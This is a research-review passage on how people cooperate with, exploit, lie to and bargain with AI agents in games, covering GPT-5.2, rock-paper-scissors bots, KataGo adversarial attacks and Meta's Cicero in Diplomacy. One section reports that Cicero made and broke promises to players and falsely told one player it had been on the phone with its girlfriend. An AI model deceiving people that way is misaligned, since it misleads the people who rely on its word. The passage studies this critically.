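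$$45p > 17(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{17}{62} \approx 0.27$$

### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Of the 234 participants, 180 played with GPT-5.2 and 54 with another person. Those paired with GPT-5.2 had either no chat, three minutes of chat before each game, or two minutes before every round. The human pairs could chat for 40 seconds before every round. In each of the seven games, participants played with a new person or a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 that had no memory of earlier games.

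| Partner and chat | Rounds in which participants cooperated | First rounds in which they cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before each game | 84% | 92% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 89% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% | 83% |

GPT-5.2 opened almost every game by cooperating, with or without chat. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the person defected first 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 then nearly always retaliated, for an average of 2.4 rounds. About 40% of people in these games played as if their strategy was to always defect, which lowered their payoffs against this agent.

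Anwar and Georgalos compare this with the exploitation of a benevolent machine, but exploitation is supposed to benefit the exploiter, and here it usually didn't. People may have expected GPT-5.2 to defect, or expected it not to retaliate. The researchers did not ask them what they expected, so the reason is unknown.

Some people seem to have learned from experience. Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With one chat before each game, it was already 79% in the first three. People probably learned from the chat what they would otherwise have had to discover by playing, since GPT-5.2 often described a rule such as tit-for-tat and then followed it.

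That may also be why further chats added so little. Two people can use a conversation to repair trust after one of them defects, but GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so there was little damaged trust to repair.

People's strategies also seemed to depend on whether their partner was a person or an AI. With chat before every round, tit-for-tat best described about 40% of people who played with another person, but almost nobody who played with GPT-5.2. The estimated share who cooperated unconditionally was 15% with a person and 40% with GPT-5.2, although this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062).

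These strategies are hard to tell apart when the partner keeps cooperating. If both players cooperate for five rounds, someone who would have retaliated against a defection plays the same way as someone who would always have forgiven. When people played with GPT-5.2 and chatted before every round, only 16% of rounds followed a defection and so could help distinguish the strategies. People may have been just as ready to retaliate against GPT-5.2 as against a person, but had fewer chances to do so.

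People also wrote differently to GPT-5.2 than to each other. Between humans, the typical message was two words long. With GPT-5.2, people wrote more about payoffs and whether it would keep its word, perhaps because it sent them long, strategic messages. In these chats, the players kept 94% to 98% of their promises to return cooperation but carried out only half of their threats to punish a defection. These figures combine people's statements with GPT-5.2's, so they do not show how reliable the people were.

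### What the machine penalty depends on

The machine penalty, or the drop in cooperation when people know their partner is a machine, varies widely between these experiments. Some change only the partner's identity, while others also change how the partner behaves.

| Experiment | What differed between the human and machine conditions | Cooperation with a person and with a machine |
|---|---|---|
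| Karpus and colleagues, trust game in the United States | Identity of a partner that had already cooperated | 75% and 34% |
| Karpus and colleagues, trust game in Japan | Identity of a partner that had already cooperated | 66% and 56%, not a significant difference |
| Dvorak and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Whether the partner or ChatGPT decided | 56% and 49% |
| Harrell and Traeger, repeated prisoner's dilemma | Description of the same program | Lower with a "bot" |
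| Wang and colleagues, fair agents | Identity, messages and choices | No significant difference |
| Anwar and Georgalos, chat before every round | Identity, messages, choices, time to chat and laboratory | 76% and 85% |

The trust game and the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues and by Harrell and Traeger isolate the effect of learning that a machine is making the decisions. The other two measure the effect of replacing a person with a particular agent. In those two, an agent that is more reliable than most people could win enough cooperation to hide any tendency to cooperate less with machines.

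There are signs of this in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. People reached more agreements with fair agents than with other people but also broke more of them, and the overall rate of cooperation was about the same. People treated a promise to a machine as less binding, even though an operator might be satisfied with the overall rate.

One-off play can't fully explain the penalty, because Harrell and Traeger found it over ten rounds and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues over 50. *The effects of social presence on cooperative trust with algorithms* (2023), by Liefooghe, Min and Aarts, reports a similar result in a long trust game with 101 people. Participants trusted their opponent 43% of the time when they thought it was the experimenter and 23% when they thought it was an algorithm. Trust in the algorithm also fell faster.

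But the people who thought they were playing the experimenter had also met her on a video call. A third group met her on a call and then played an algorithm in her presence. They trusted it 30% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate in either of the other groups. Part of the gap may therefore have come from meeting a person. The points were also worth no money, so players risked no money by trusting their opponent.

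The evidence that silence causes the penalty is incomplete. Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty when people could chat, but they did not test pairs of people who played in silence. Chat would have removed a penalty of 11 percentage points if those pairs had cooperated in 60% of rounds, but there would have been no penalty to remove if they had cooperated in 40%.

Anwar and Georgalos compare their results with an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler, in which people playing each other without chat cooperated in only 26% of rounds. That figure isn't a suitable baseline because, although the game was the same, one action in ten in the earlier experiment registered as its opposite, which made cooperation riskier. Cooperation was worthwhile only if a player believed there was at least a 40% chance of meeting a cooperative partner, instead of 27%.

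Even the effect of chatting with GPT-5.2 is slightly uncertain, because the silent games took place in Birmingham and the games with chat in Lancaster. But the two universities have similar students, and location alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 35 percentage points. The much smaller gap between GPT-5.2 and human partners is less reliable, because it also comes from comparing the two laboratories and it shrank to three points in the last three games. The finding that one chat works as well as many is more reliable, because both groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster.

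Chat doesn't always remove the penalty either. Everyone in the experiment by Wang and colleagues could exchange messages, yet people still cooperated less with the helpful agents than with other people. Those participants were Chinese students, so the penalty isn't limited to Western countries. The penalty differs between Japan and the United States, but comparing the two doesn't show whether culture, language, economic conditions or something else causes the difference.

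The age of the agents is the hardest explanation to check, because no study here replaced an old agent with a new one while keeping everything else the same. The AI in Karpus and colleagues' experiments only reproduced how often humans had cooperated. Harrell and Traeger used fixed rules, and Anwar and Georgalos used a recent chatbot that could explain its plans. But a newer model is not always necessary to change the result, since Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three of their agents and changing its instructions was enough to produce or avoid a penalty.

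## How people find and exploit an agent's weaknesses

In the social dilemmas above, exploiting an agent took little skill. Anyone can see how to take advantage of a partner that always cooperates, and people mainly differed in whether they were willing to. In a competitive game, a person has to find something predictable in the agent's play and then work out how to exploit it, which usually takes practice.

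Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game for studying how people find and exploit an agent's weaknesses. A player who chooses at random wins a third of rounds on average against any opponent, so someone who keeps winning more must be responding to a pattern in the opponent's play, knowingly or not.

### Seven bots with fixed habits

Brockbank and Vul (2024), in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, had 217 students play 300 rounds each against one of seven bots. A win earned three points, a loss cost one and a tie earned nothing. The students knew that they would face the same opponent throughout, but not who or what it was. Each bot followed its rule in 90% of rounds and made one of the other two moves in the rest, so a student who knew the rule could win about 90% of the time. Brockbank (2023), in *Building Mental Models of Others Over Repeated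 Interactions*, gives the rules and results in detail:

| How the bot chose its next move | Rounds the students won |
|---|---|
| The move that beats its own last move (rock, then paper) | 59% to 67% |
| The move that loses to its own last move (rock, then scissors) | 59% to 67% |
| The move that beats the student's last move | 59% to 67% |
| The student's last move | 59% to 67% |
| After a win, the same move; after a loss, the move that beats its last one; after a tie, the move that loses to it | 41% |
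| After a win, the move that beats its last one; after a loss, the move that loses to it; after a tie, the same move | 40% |
| A different habit for each combination of the last result and its own last change of move | 34% |

Students quickly learned to beat all four bots whose next move depended on a single earlier move. For two of these bots, winning is weak evidence that students had worked out the pattern, because they could win by repeating a fixed sequence without paying attention to the bot. One bot copies the student's previous move. Each move in the cycle rock, paper, scissors beats the one before it, so a student who repeats that cycle would win 90% of rounds. The reverse order works just as well against the bot that tries to beat the student's previous move.

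The two bots that base their next move on their own last one are a better test of whether students tracked their opponent. These bots also cycle through the three moves in a fixed order, but every random move shifts them to a different point in the cycle, so a person who stops watching loses track of where the bot is. Students did about as well against these two, which suggests that they were tracking the opponent.

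They had much more trouble when the bot's rule depended on the result of the last round. They began to exploit these bots only in the last 100 rounds, and even then they won reliably only after a tie. Brockbank suggests that this partial success came from a habit in how students chose each move based on their own previous one. The fifth bot in the table shows how that could work. Suppose a student keeps playing rock. After a tie, the bot plays scissors and loses, then goes back to rock and ties again. The student wins every second round, always after a tie, without knowing the rule. This lasts until the bot randomly plays paper and wins. It then repeats paper until the student tries something else.

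Students did no better than chance against the last bot. They may have been playing too fast to find its rule. On average they finished 300 rounds in under 12 minutes, or about 2.3 seconds per round, so someone who stopped to take notes might have done better.

### Bots that look for habits in people

In a second experiment, 192 students each faced one of eight bots. Each bot counted one kind of pattern in the student's moves, used the counts to predict the next move, and played whatever would beat it. One of the simplest counted how often the student switched to the move that beats their last one, switched to the move that loses to it, or repeated it. If a student usually switches to the move that beats their last one and has just played rock, the bot predicts paper and plays scissors.

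| Counts the bot kept | Example of what it tracked | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | How the student's move relates to their own last move | Students, against both bots |
| 9 | What the student does after a win, a loss or a tie | Students against one bot, nobody against the other two |
| 27 | What the student plays after each combination of their last two moves | The bots, all three times |

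Of 47 students, 39 won more rounds than they lost against the two simplest bots, but only 8 of 46 broke even or better against the two most successful ones. The bot that tracked students' reactions to wins, losses and ties gained nothing, although students had been poor at exploiting such patterns in an opponent. Hiding a habit may be easier than spotting one, since a player can hide it without knowing what the opponent is looking for.

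Hiding a habit only brings a player level, however. To come out ahead, students had to lead the bot into wrong predictions. Brockbank and Vul measured how strong each habit was by its information gain. If $p_i$ is the share of rounds in which a student made each of the three kinds of change, then in bits:

$$IG = \log_2 3 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The score is zero for a student who makes all three changes equally often and 1.58 for one who always makes the same change. A student who makes one change half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time scores 0.085.

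Two of the simple bots each tracked one pattern in students' play: either how they responded to the bot's moves or how they followed their own. Students became more regular in the pattern their bot did not track. To test whether such a habit could win, the researchers simulated 1,000 players who followed their own moves by a fixed rule against the bot that tracked responses to its moves. About 36% finished 40 to 80 wins ahead, most of the others roughly broke even, and about 10% lost every round. A rigid habit is therefore risky, and the students probably kept one only while it was working. Simulated players who responded to the bot's moves by a fixed rule had no advantage against the other bot, so it is still unclear how students beat that one.

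### How language models handle the same opponents

Students may have failed against the harder bots because they never thought of the right rule, or because they thought of it but couldn't confirm it. Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, explored this with a program built on GPT-4o. The program writes guesses about the opponent's rule in plain language, checks how well each one predicts the next moves, and plays by the best one. Like the students, it beat most of the simple bots and struggled with the harder ones, but it also failed against the bot that copies, which people find easy.

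When the researchers told the program each bot's rule, it won more than 80% of rounds against every bot except the most complex. Letting it make more guesses of the same kind did not solve the problem. For this program, then, the hard part was thinking of the right rule. The same may be true of people, but the students were never told the rules, so their records don't show whether it is.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four language models play all 15 bots and compared the results with the students' games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than the students did, largely because they found the patterns sooner. They did especially well against the two bots whose rule depended on the last result. Neither the students nor the models beat the most complex fixed bot. The smaller GPT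 OSS 120B got worse as the game went on.

To find out what the players were doing differently, the researchers searched for short programs that predict a player's next move. They used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes and revises the programs. For each type of player, they examined the simplest program that predicted nearly as well as the best one. The program for people keeps three numbers, for how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The Gemini programs keep nine, for how often each move follows each possible previous move, and the GPT-5.1 program keeps 27, because it uses the previous two moves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models win more because they track the opponent's play in more detail.

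To explain how people beat a bot that cycles through the three moves, the human program needs more than three numbers, because the bot plays each move equally often. Another part of the program keeps a score for each possible reply to each of the nine combinations of moves in the last round, and adjusts that score according to what the reply earned. A player like this can learn which move works after a round of rock against paper without working out the opponent's rule.

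It would learn slowly, because it has 27 scores to fill in over 300 rounds and updates only the score of the move it made. The programs for the language models also update the scores of the moves not made. Any player could do the same, since the opponent's move shows what rock, paper and scissors would each have earned.

Wang and colleagues offer these programs as hypotheses about what drives behaviour, and the human program averages over people who may have played very differently from one another. The comparison was also uneven, because the language models received a written record of all earlier rounds before every move, while the students saw the latest result and the running score and had to remember the rest.

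### Searching for weaknesses in strong agents

The rock-paper-scissors bots were designed with a weakness, but nobody knew whether the agents DeepMind trained to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena had one that people could exploit. In the game, two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, and players can tag opponents to send them back to base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) found in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* that the agents won more often than experienced human players. The researchers then asked two professional game testers to look for a way to beat a fixed pair of agents.

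On a single complicated map, the testers were winning consistently after six hours. They played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents took most often, mapped those routes, and talked to each other during play to bring the flag home by other routes. When the map changed every game, they never found a reliable strategy. Even after 12 hours of practice, they won 25% of games and drew 6.3%. According to IEEE Spectrum, DeepMind's 2019 paper in *Science* left out the testers' success on the single map, though a supplementary document reported it.

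The agents reacted faster than people, so strategy wasn't the only reason the testers lost. In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) therefore trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. The people testing these agents for weaknesses won 30% of games, compared with 21% for strong players and 12% for intermediate ones. Looking for weaknesses may have helped, but the testers may also just have been better players.

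In 2017, OpenAI let visitors at a tournament play its one-on-one bot for the battle game Dota 2, which had beaten professionals. The company's *More on Dota 2* reports that the visitors played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of winning strategy. In one, the player lured away the bot's computer-controlled soldiers as soon as they appeared, which the bot handled badly.

Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a whole team of five and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for a few days. Berner and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least 16 of them did so only once. These results are good evidence that the agent was hard to beat, but weaker evidence that it had no weakness people could learn to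 exploit, because the average team played only 2.3 games, hardly enough to notice a pattern, let alone practise against it.

### A weakness that another program found

In Go, a program was used to search for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained this second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* in 2023 that it won more than 97% of games. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring, rather than by playing Go well in the usual sense. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it.

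Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick from the attacking program's games. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he had beaten KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. People had played against superhuman Go programs for years without this weakness becoming widely known, and the newspaper reported that the attacking program had played more than a million games to find it. Pelrine's wins show that a person can understand and carry out such an attack, but not that people would have discovered it without the program.

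Fixing the weakness proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. One version of KataGo had practised on positions containing such rings, a second had trained repeatedly against new attackers, and a third used a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against them, respectively, mostly with new variations on the ring. Some of the defences did stop known attacks, so a person who had memorised the original trick might fail against a repaired program, even though another program could soon find a new variation that worked.

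### What people need in order to exploit an agent

A fixed agent is easier to learn, but the two Capture the Flag tests show that being fixed isn't enough to make an agent exploitable. The agents were fixed in both tests, but the same mistakes recurred in a form the testers could prepare for only when play stayed on a single map. An agent that changes its play can also be exploited. The simple bots in the second rock-paper-scissors experiment updated their predictions after every round, but always in the same way, and students exploited this.

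Feedback probably matters as much as time. In rock-paper-scissors, the student sees within seconds what the bot played and whether the reply worked. In a full game of Dota 2, five people make many decisions before they learn who won, and they can tell little from one result about which decision mattered. Visitors who played the one-on-one bot had a shorter game and only their own choices to examine. This could help explain why they found repeatable strategies and most of the later teams did not. But the two agents also differed in strength, and OpenAI didn't test the explanation.

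Players can also learn about a weakness from others instead of finding it themselves. The Capture the Flag testers pooled what they noticed, and Pelrine started from a weakness that a program had already exposed. He still had to get KataGo to form the ring and then surround the ring before KataGo defended it. None of these researchers compared people who were told about a weakness with people who had to find it, so it is unclear how much practice a good description can replace.

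## Lying, trusting and bargaining with AI in Diplomacy and negotiation games

In the competitive games above, people can study only an agent's moves. In Diplomacy and bargaining games, they also have to decide how much to trust its promises, whether to accept its offers, and how honest or generous to be in return.

Diplomacy's map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. After private talks between pairs of players, everyone submits one order for each army or fleet. A unit can hold its ground, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. If a French army holds Belgium and a German army attacks it without support, the two are equally strong and neither moves. If England supports the attack, Germany takes Belgium. England may have promised its support to France during the talks, and France learns that the promise was broken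 only when the orders are revealed.

### How Cicero ties its messages to its moves

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, introduced Cicero, an agent built at Meta that negotiates in ordinary English. Before it sends a message, it goes through four steps:

1. It predicts what each player will do, based on the board and its conversations.
2. It chooses its own best move against those predictions. It also chooses a move for the person it is writing to, picking the one that helps Cicero most among those the person might plausibly make.
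3. A language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games writes a message to fit the two moves.
4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the planned moves or would leave Cicero worse off.

Cicero replans every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its latest plan. Its orders can therefore differ from what it said in an earlier message, even if that message matched its plan at the time.

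The prediction step determines how far a person can influence Cicero by talking. To predict player $i$, Cicero looks for the behaviour $\pi_i$ that maximises:

$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is how well the player does, given everyone else's behaviour $\pi_{-i}$. The term $\tau_i$ is what people usually do after a conversation like this one, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the player's behaviour $\pi_i$ departs from it, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a departure counts. A promise shifts $\tau_i$, so Cicero treats the promised move as more likely, but less so if the player would gain by breaking the promise. Cicero does not separately label messages as lies.

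In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, offers England a truce. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for a French withdrawal, Cicero estimates an 85% chance that England will leave and pulls back. If England demands that France also move two armies away from the coast, Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves the armies where they are.

### A league whose players did not know

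Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. The league's scoring rewards large leads. If player $i$ ends with $c_i$ supply centres, the score is:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}$$

If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the leader scores 100/238, or 42%. The player with half as many centres scores only about 11%.

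Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Meta did not tell players that an agent, Cicero, was in their game, although the website told its users in general terms that it took part in AI research. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human and expected people to treat a known bot differently. In an earlier experiment without messages, several players had said they tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. Meta told everyone afterwards and asked for permission to publish their games.

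No in-game message suggested that anyone had noticed that one player was an AI, though one person voiced a suspicion in the chat after a game. Players had up to six conversations to keep up in five minutes, which left little time to wonder. The league therefore shows how people negotiate with an AI they take for a person.

### Playing with a bot in the room

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games in which people knew they would be playing with a computer but not which opponents it controlled. Turns lasted ten minutes. Players recorded their planned moves before each negotiation, marked every message they sent or received as honest or not, and guessed which opponents were AI.

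Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it had more chances to win because copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and people filled 69. If all the players had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games. The average number of supply centres is a fairer comparison. Cicero averaged more than people did as each of the seven countries, with a lead that ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

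Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people can reliably identify the bot. They measured this with an F-score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of opponents labelled as Cicero who really were) with recall $R$ (the share of Cicero's seats that the player labelled correctly):

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end, but bots were in the majority. In a game with three people, each faced four copies of Cicero and two humans. Someone who called all six opponents bots would have a precision of 4/6 and a recall of 1, which gives an F-score of 0.80. So part of the rise could come from people becoming more willing to call anyone a bot. People who had met Cicero in an earlier game scored higher than newcomers, but they may have learned how many bots to expect as well as how Cicero writes. Counting how often players mistook a human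 for Cicero would separate better detection from a greater willingness to guess "bot".

### How often people lied to Cicero

Players marked 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to other people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues divide both numbers by all 7,395 messages that people sent, which gives 3.7% and 0.6% and makes lying to Cicero look six times as common. But people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, so each count should be divided by the number of messages sent to that type of recipient.

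| Recipient | Messages from people | Marked as lies | Share of all human messages | Share of messages to this recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 5,151 | 273 | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Another person | 2,276 | 45 | 0.6% | 2.0% |

(The two message counts add up to 32 more than the stated total, too few to matter here.)

People still lied to Cicero two to three times as often as they lied to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think this was because players believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. That would be a sensible adaptation to an agent that plans one turn at a time, but there are other possibilities. Players may lie most to whoever threatens them, and Cicero was usually the strongest player on the board. A few players who lied often could also account for many of the 273 messages. And early in a game, people were often unsure whether they were writing to Cicero.

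People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Their suspicions were a poor guide to actual lying, at least in messages between humans, where senders also labeled their own lies. Recipients flagged 162 of these 2,276 messages, but only five of the 162 were among the 45 that senders had labeled as lies. Flagging 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

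### Broken promises and failed persuasion

The researchers also wrote a program to find broken commitments, where a player promised a move and then did not order it. It flagged 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero. The totals were closer. Within the same pairings of a person and Cicero, it flagged 63 broken commitments by people and 53 by Cicero. Cicero's rate is lower partly because it wrote more messages.

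In a sample of 4,792 messages, the program flagged 39, but experts agreed with only 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. It missed another eight. If it raised false alarms at the same rate for people and Cicero, about 21 of the 63 human cases and 28 of Cicero's 53 were mistakes. That would leave 42 for people and 25 for Cicero, a wider gap in Cicero's favour. But short replies such as "Sure" could cause false alarms, and if people wrote more such replies than Cicero did, the gap would be smaller.

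By this measure, people broke promises to Cicero no more often than promises to each other (1.2% versus 1.5% of messages), although they said they lied to it more. The program checks only specific moves, so it cannot catch someone who promises an alliance without meaning it, which Wongkamjan and colleagues say people often did. It also counts an honest change of mind as a broken promise. People may have told Cicero more of the lies that the program misses.

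To detect persuasion, the program also had to compare players' final orders with the plans they had before talking. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. The program's precision was higher here, at 0.81.

| Who made the suggestion | Recipient | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 21.1% |
| Person | Cicero | 8.6% |
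| Cicero | Person | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People changed their plans for Cicero about half as often as they did for another person. They may have discounted advice from a suspected bot, or Cicero's suggestions may have been less useful to them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody made the same suggestions under a human name. In a survey with 42 responses, about 45% agreed that human players communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that AI players did. About half said they did not enjoy talking with the AIs. Cicero's language model was small and predates ChatGPT, so these figures are weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be.

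Cicero may not need persuasion to win. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, some copies could send messages and the others could not. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while the most useful form of messaging added 0.2 compared with sending random messages, which was indistinguishable from zero. Copies of Cicero are hard to persuade, so messages could matter more in games with people.

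### Deception in the transcripts

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the transcripts and disagreed. In one game, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised to protect England if anyone invaded it. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. The human player asked why, and concluded that Cicero was now "obviously a threat to everyone".

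Cicero also made a false statement that had nothing to do with moves. After its servers went down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth, so they do not need to show that Cicero intended anything. But they call the North Sea case premeditated, because Cicero made its promise to England after its plan with Germany. Cicero's design makes a long-range plot unlikely. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, its reasoning about dialogue covered only the current turn's moves and did not model how a message would affect a relationship later in the game. Cicero could still mislead a player without such a plot, because its messages follow its own plan only for the current turn. For later turns, they follow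 a prediction of what a human would intend, so a promise about what Cicero will do if someone invades has little connection to anything it has planned. The filters also tend to remove messages that would reveal an attack to its victim.

These transcripts are compatible with the low rate of broken commitments, because Park and colleagues looked for examples and did not estimate how common they were. In Wongkamjan and colleagues' games, 53 of Cicero's messages to people were flagged, about two per game, and perhaps half of those flags were correct. At a similar rate, 40 league games would contain dozens of broken promises for a reader to find. The story about the girlfriend would not count as one, since it promised no move. A single false promise at the right moment can still decide the game for the person who receives it, even after many truthful messages.

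### Taking advice from Cicero

Cicero can also advise human players. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, adapted it to suggest moves and messages, and to update its advice whenever the player sends a message. In 12 games with 41 players, the researchers randomly chose each turn whether a player would get advice on moves, messages, both or neither.

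| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Players new to Diplomacy | 32.6% | 6.3% |
| Experienced players | 6.4% | 3.4% |

Newcomers still made some decisions themselves. At the start of a turn, about 80% of the moves they planned matched the advice. By the end of the turn, that share had fallen by about ten percentage points, because talking to the other players had given them reasons to depart from the advice.

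Everyone preferred to write their own messages. In one game, a player had just taken Warsaw from Russia and got a suggestion to calm Russia down with excuses, including "I thought you were lying". The player ignored it, asked Turkey for support instead, and held Warsaw. However, many of the messages people wrote closely resembled the ones suggested to them, so the acceptance rate understates how much people used the suggestions.

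Players gained the most supply centres on turns when they had both kinds of advice, and did slightly worse than average with none. Advice on messages alone was associated with worse results. Only one player was eliminated across the five games in which newcomers received both kinds of advice, where three or four would be typical. These results are weak evidence because there were only twelve games. Advice on one turn can also help a player several turns later, when the comparison counts the player as having none.

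### Bargaining over a shrinking sum

Bargaining games can measure how much people will give up and for whom, which is hard to tell in Diplomacy because lying, tactics and alliances are so mixed together. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people in Osaka, split equally into three groups, play ten rounds of alternating-offer bargaining. One group bargained with other people. The other two bargained with GPT-5.4, whose points went to nobody in one group and could count towards another participant's pay in the other.

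In each round, two players divide 100 points. Player 1 makes an offer. If player 2 refuses, player 2 makes a counteroffer, and if player 1 refuses that, player 1 makes a final offer. If player 2 refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each delay multiplies player 1's payoff by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4, so waiting hurts player 2 more.

To find out what two purely selfish players would do, start from the last stage:

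- In stage 3, player 2 would take anything over nothing, so player 1 can keep all 100 points.
- In stage 2, player 1 can therefore wait for 100 points that will have shrunk by a further factor of 0.6. Player 2 has to offer 0.6 × 100 = 60 and keeps 40.
- In stage 1, player 2 can wait for those 40 points, which would by then be worth 0.4 × 40 = 16. Player 1 offers 16 and keeps 84.

Hardly anyone played this way. Of the 390 opening offers, one was exactly 16 and one was lower. People offered an average of 41.7 points to another person and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They proposed an equal split 27 times out of 130 to a person but only nine times to the AI. When the AI's points could benefit someone else, the average offer was 38.3, almost the same as when they benefited nobody.

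Fu and colleagues take the lower offers to AI as a sign that people care less about being fair to a machine. This fits the ultimatum game in Dvorak and colleagues' study, where people also offered less when ChatGPT was deciding. People may also have been testing how little the AI would accept, and those who played with it were somewhat more likely to report doing this. Either motive could lead to a low opening offer, so the two are hard to tell apart from that offer alone.

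People's responses to offers are a cleaner test of the AI's effect on them, because GPT-5.4 opened by offering 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. Player 2 could not gain by refusing 40, since even keeping all 100 points in stage 2 would be worth only 0.4 × 100 = 40. Anyone who refused was giving up money or had misjudged the game.

| Who made the offer | Offers below 50 that people accepted |
|---|---|
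| Another person | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4, points benefit nobody | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, points may benefit another participant | 97.6% |

People were about as willing to pay to punish a machine as to punish a person, even when the machine's points were worth nothing to anyone. But when a refusal could cost another participant money, refusals of these offers fell from 18 to three. The statistical test for this comparison treats the 129 and 126 decisions as independent, but only 26 people in each group made them, so a few stubborn bargainers could have strongly influenced the result.

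The payment rule also makes the result harder to interpret. Each participant had a 50% chance of being paid according to what an AI had earned from someone else, and was otherwise paid according to their own earnings. Refusing an offer therefore cost people only half as much on average as in the other AI group. This should have made refusals more common, which strengthens the finding. But to avoid hinting at generosity, Fu and colleagues told participants only that their pay might depend on the AI's earnings. Anyone who thought this meant the AI in their own game would have had a selfish reason to accept. The researchers report that most participants understood the rule, though many said it had not affected their decisions much.

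Concern for the hidden beneficiary affected what people accepted but not what they offered. Fu and colleagues suggest that people were reluctant to give up the large advantage of moving first. People may also see refusing an offer and making a low one as different kinds of harm, because a refusal destroys money that someone might have received, whereas a low offer only moves it.

Over the ten rounds, opening offers fell in all three groups, and people became more willing to accept less than half. In the later rounds, people accepted almost every such offer from GPT-5.4, while those facing other people kept refusing some. This difference was statistically significant in the last five rounds. Fu and colleagues think that people learned to see a low offer from a person as a deliberate slight and one from the AI as less personal. Participants also reported less anger and disappointment with the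 AI. But a simpler explanation is that GPT-5.4 made the same offer nearly every time. After a few rounds, people had nothing more to learn about its offers and no reason to hope that refusing one would change the next, because it had no memory of earlier rounds.

Other bargaining experiments give mixed results on how people respond to unfair offers from AI. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025) in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from humans. They also describe a study by Chen and Huang (2026) in which human retailers negotiated the wholesale price and quantity in supply contracts with suppliers played by language models. In most versions, the outcomes resembled established results for two humans. But when retailers bore the cost of unsold stock and could exchange only structured offers, the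 AI suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the profit. This happened only when both conditions held, so neither the risk nor the lack of conversation seems to explain it alone.

### Groups of people and groups of agents

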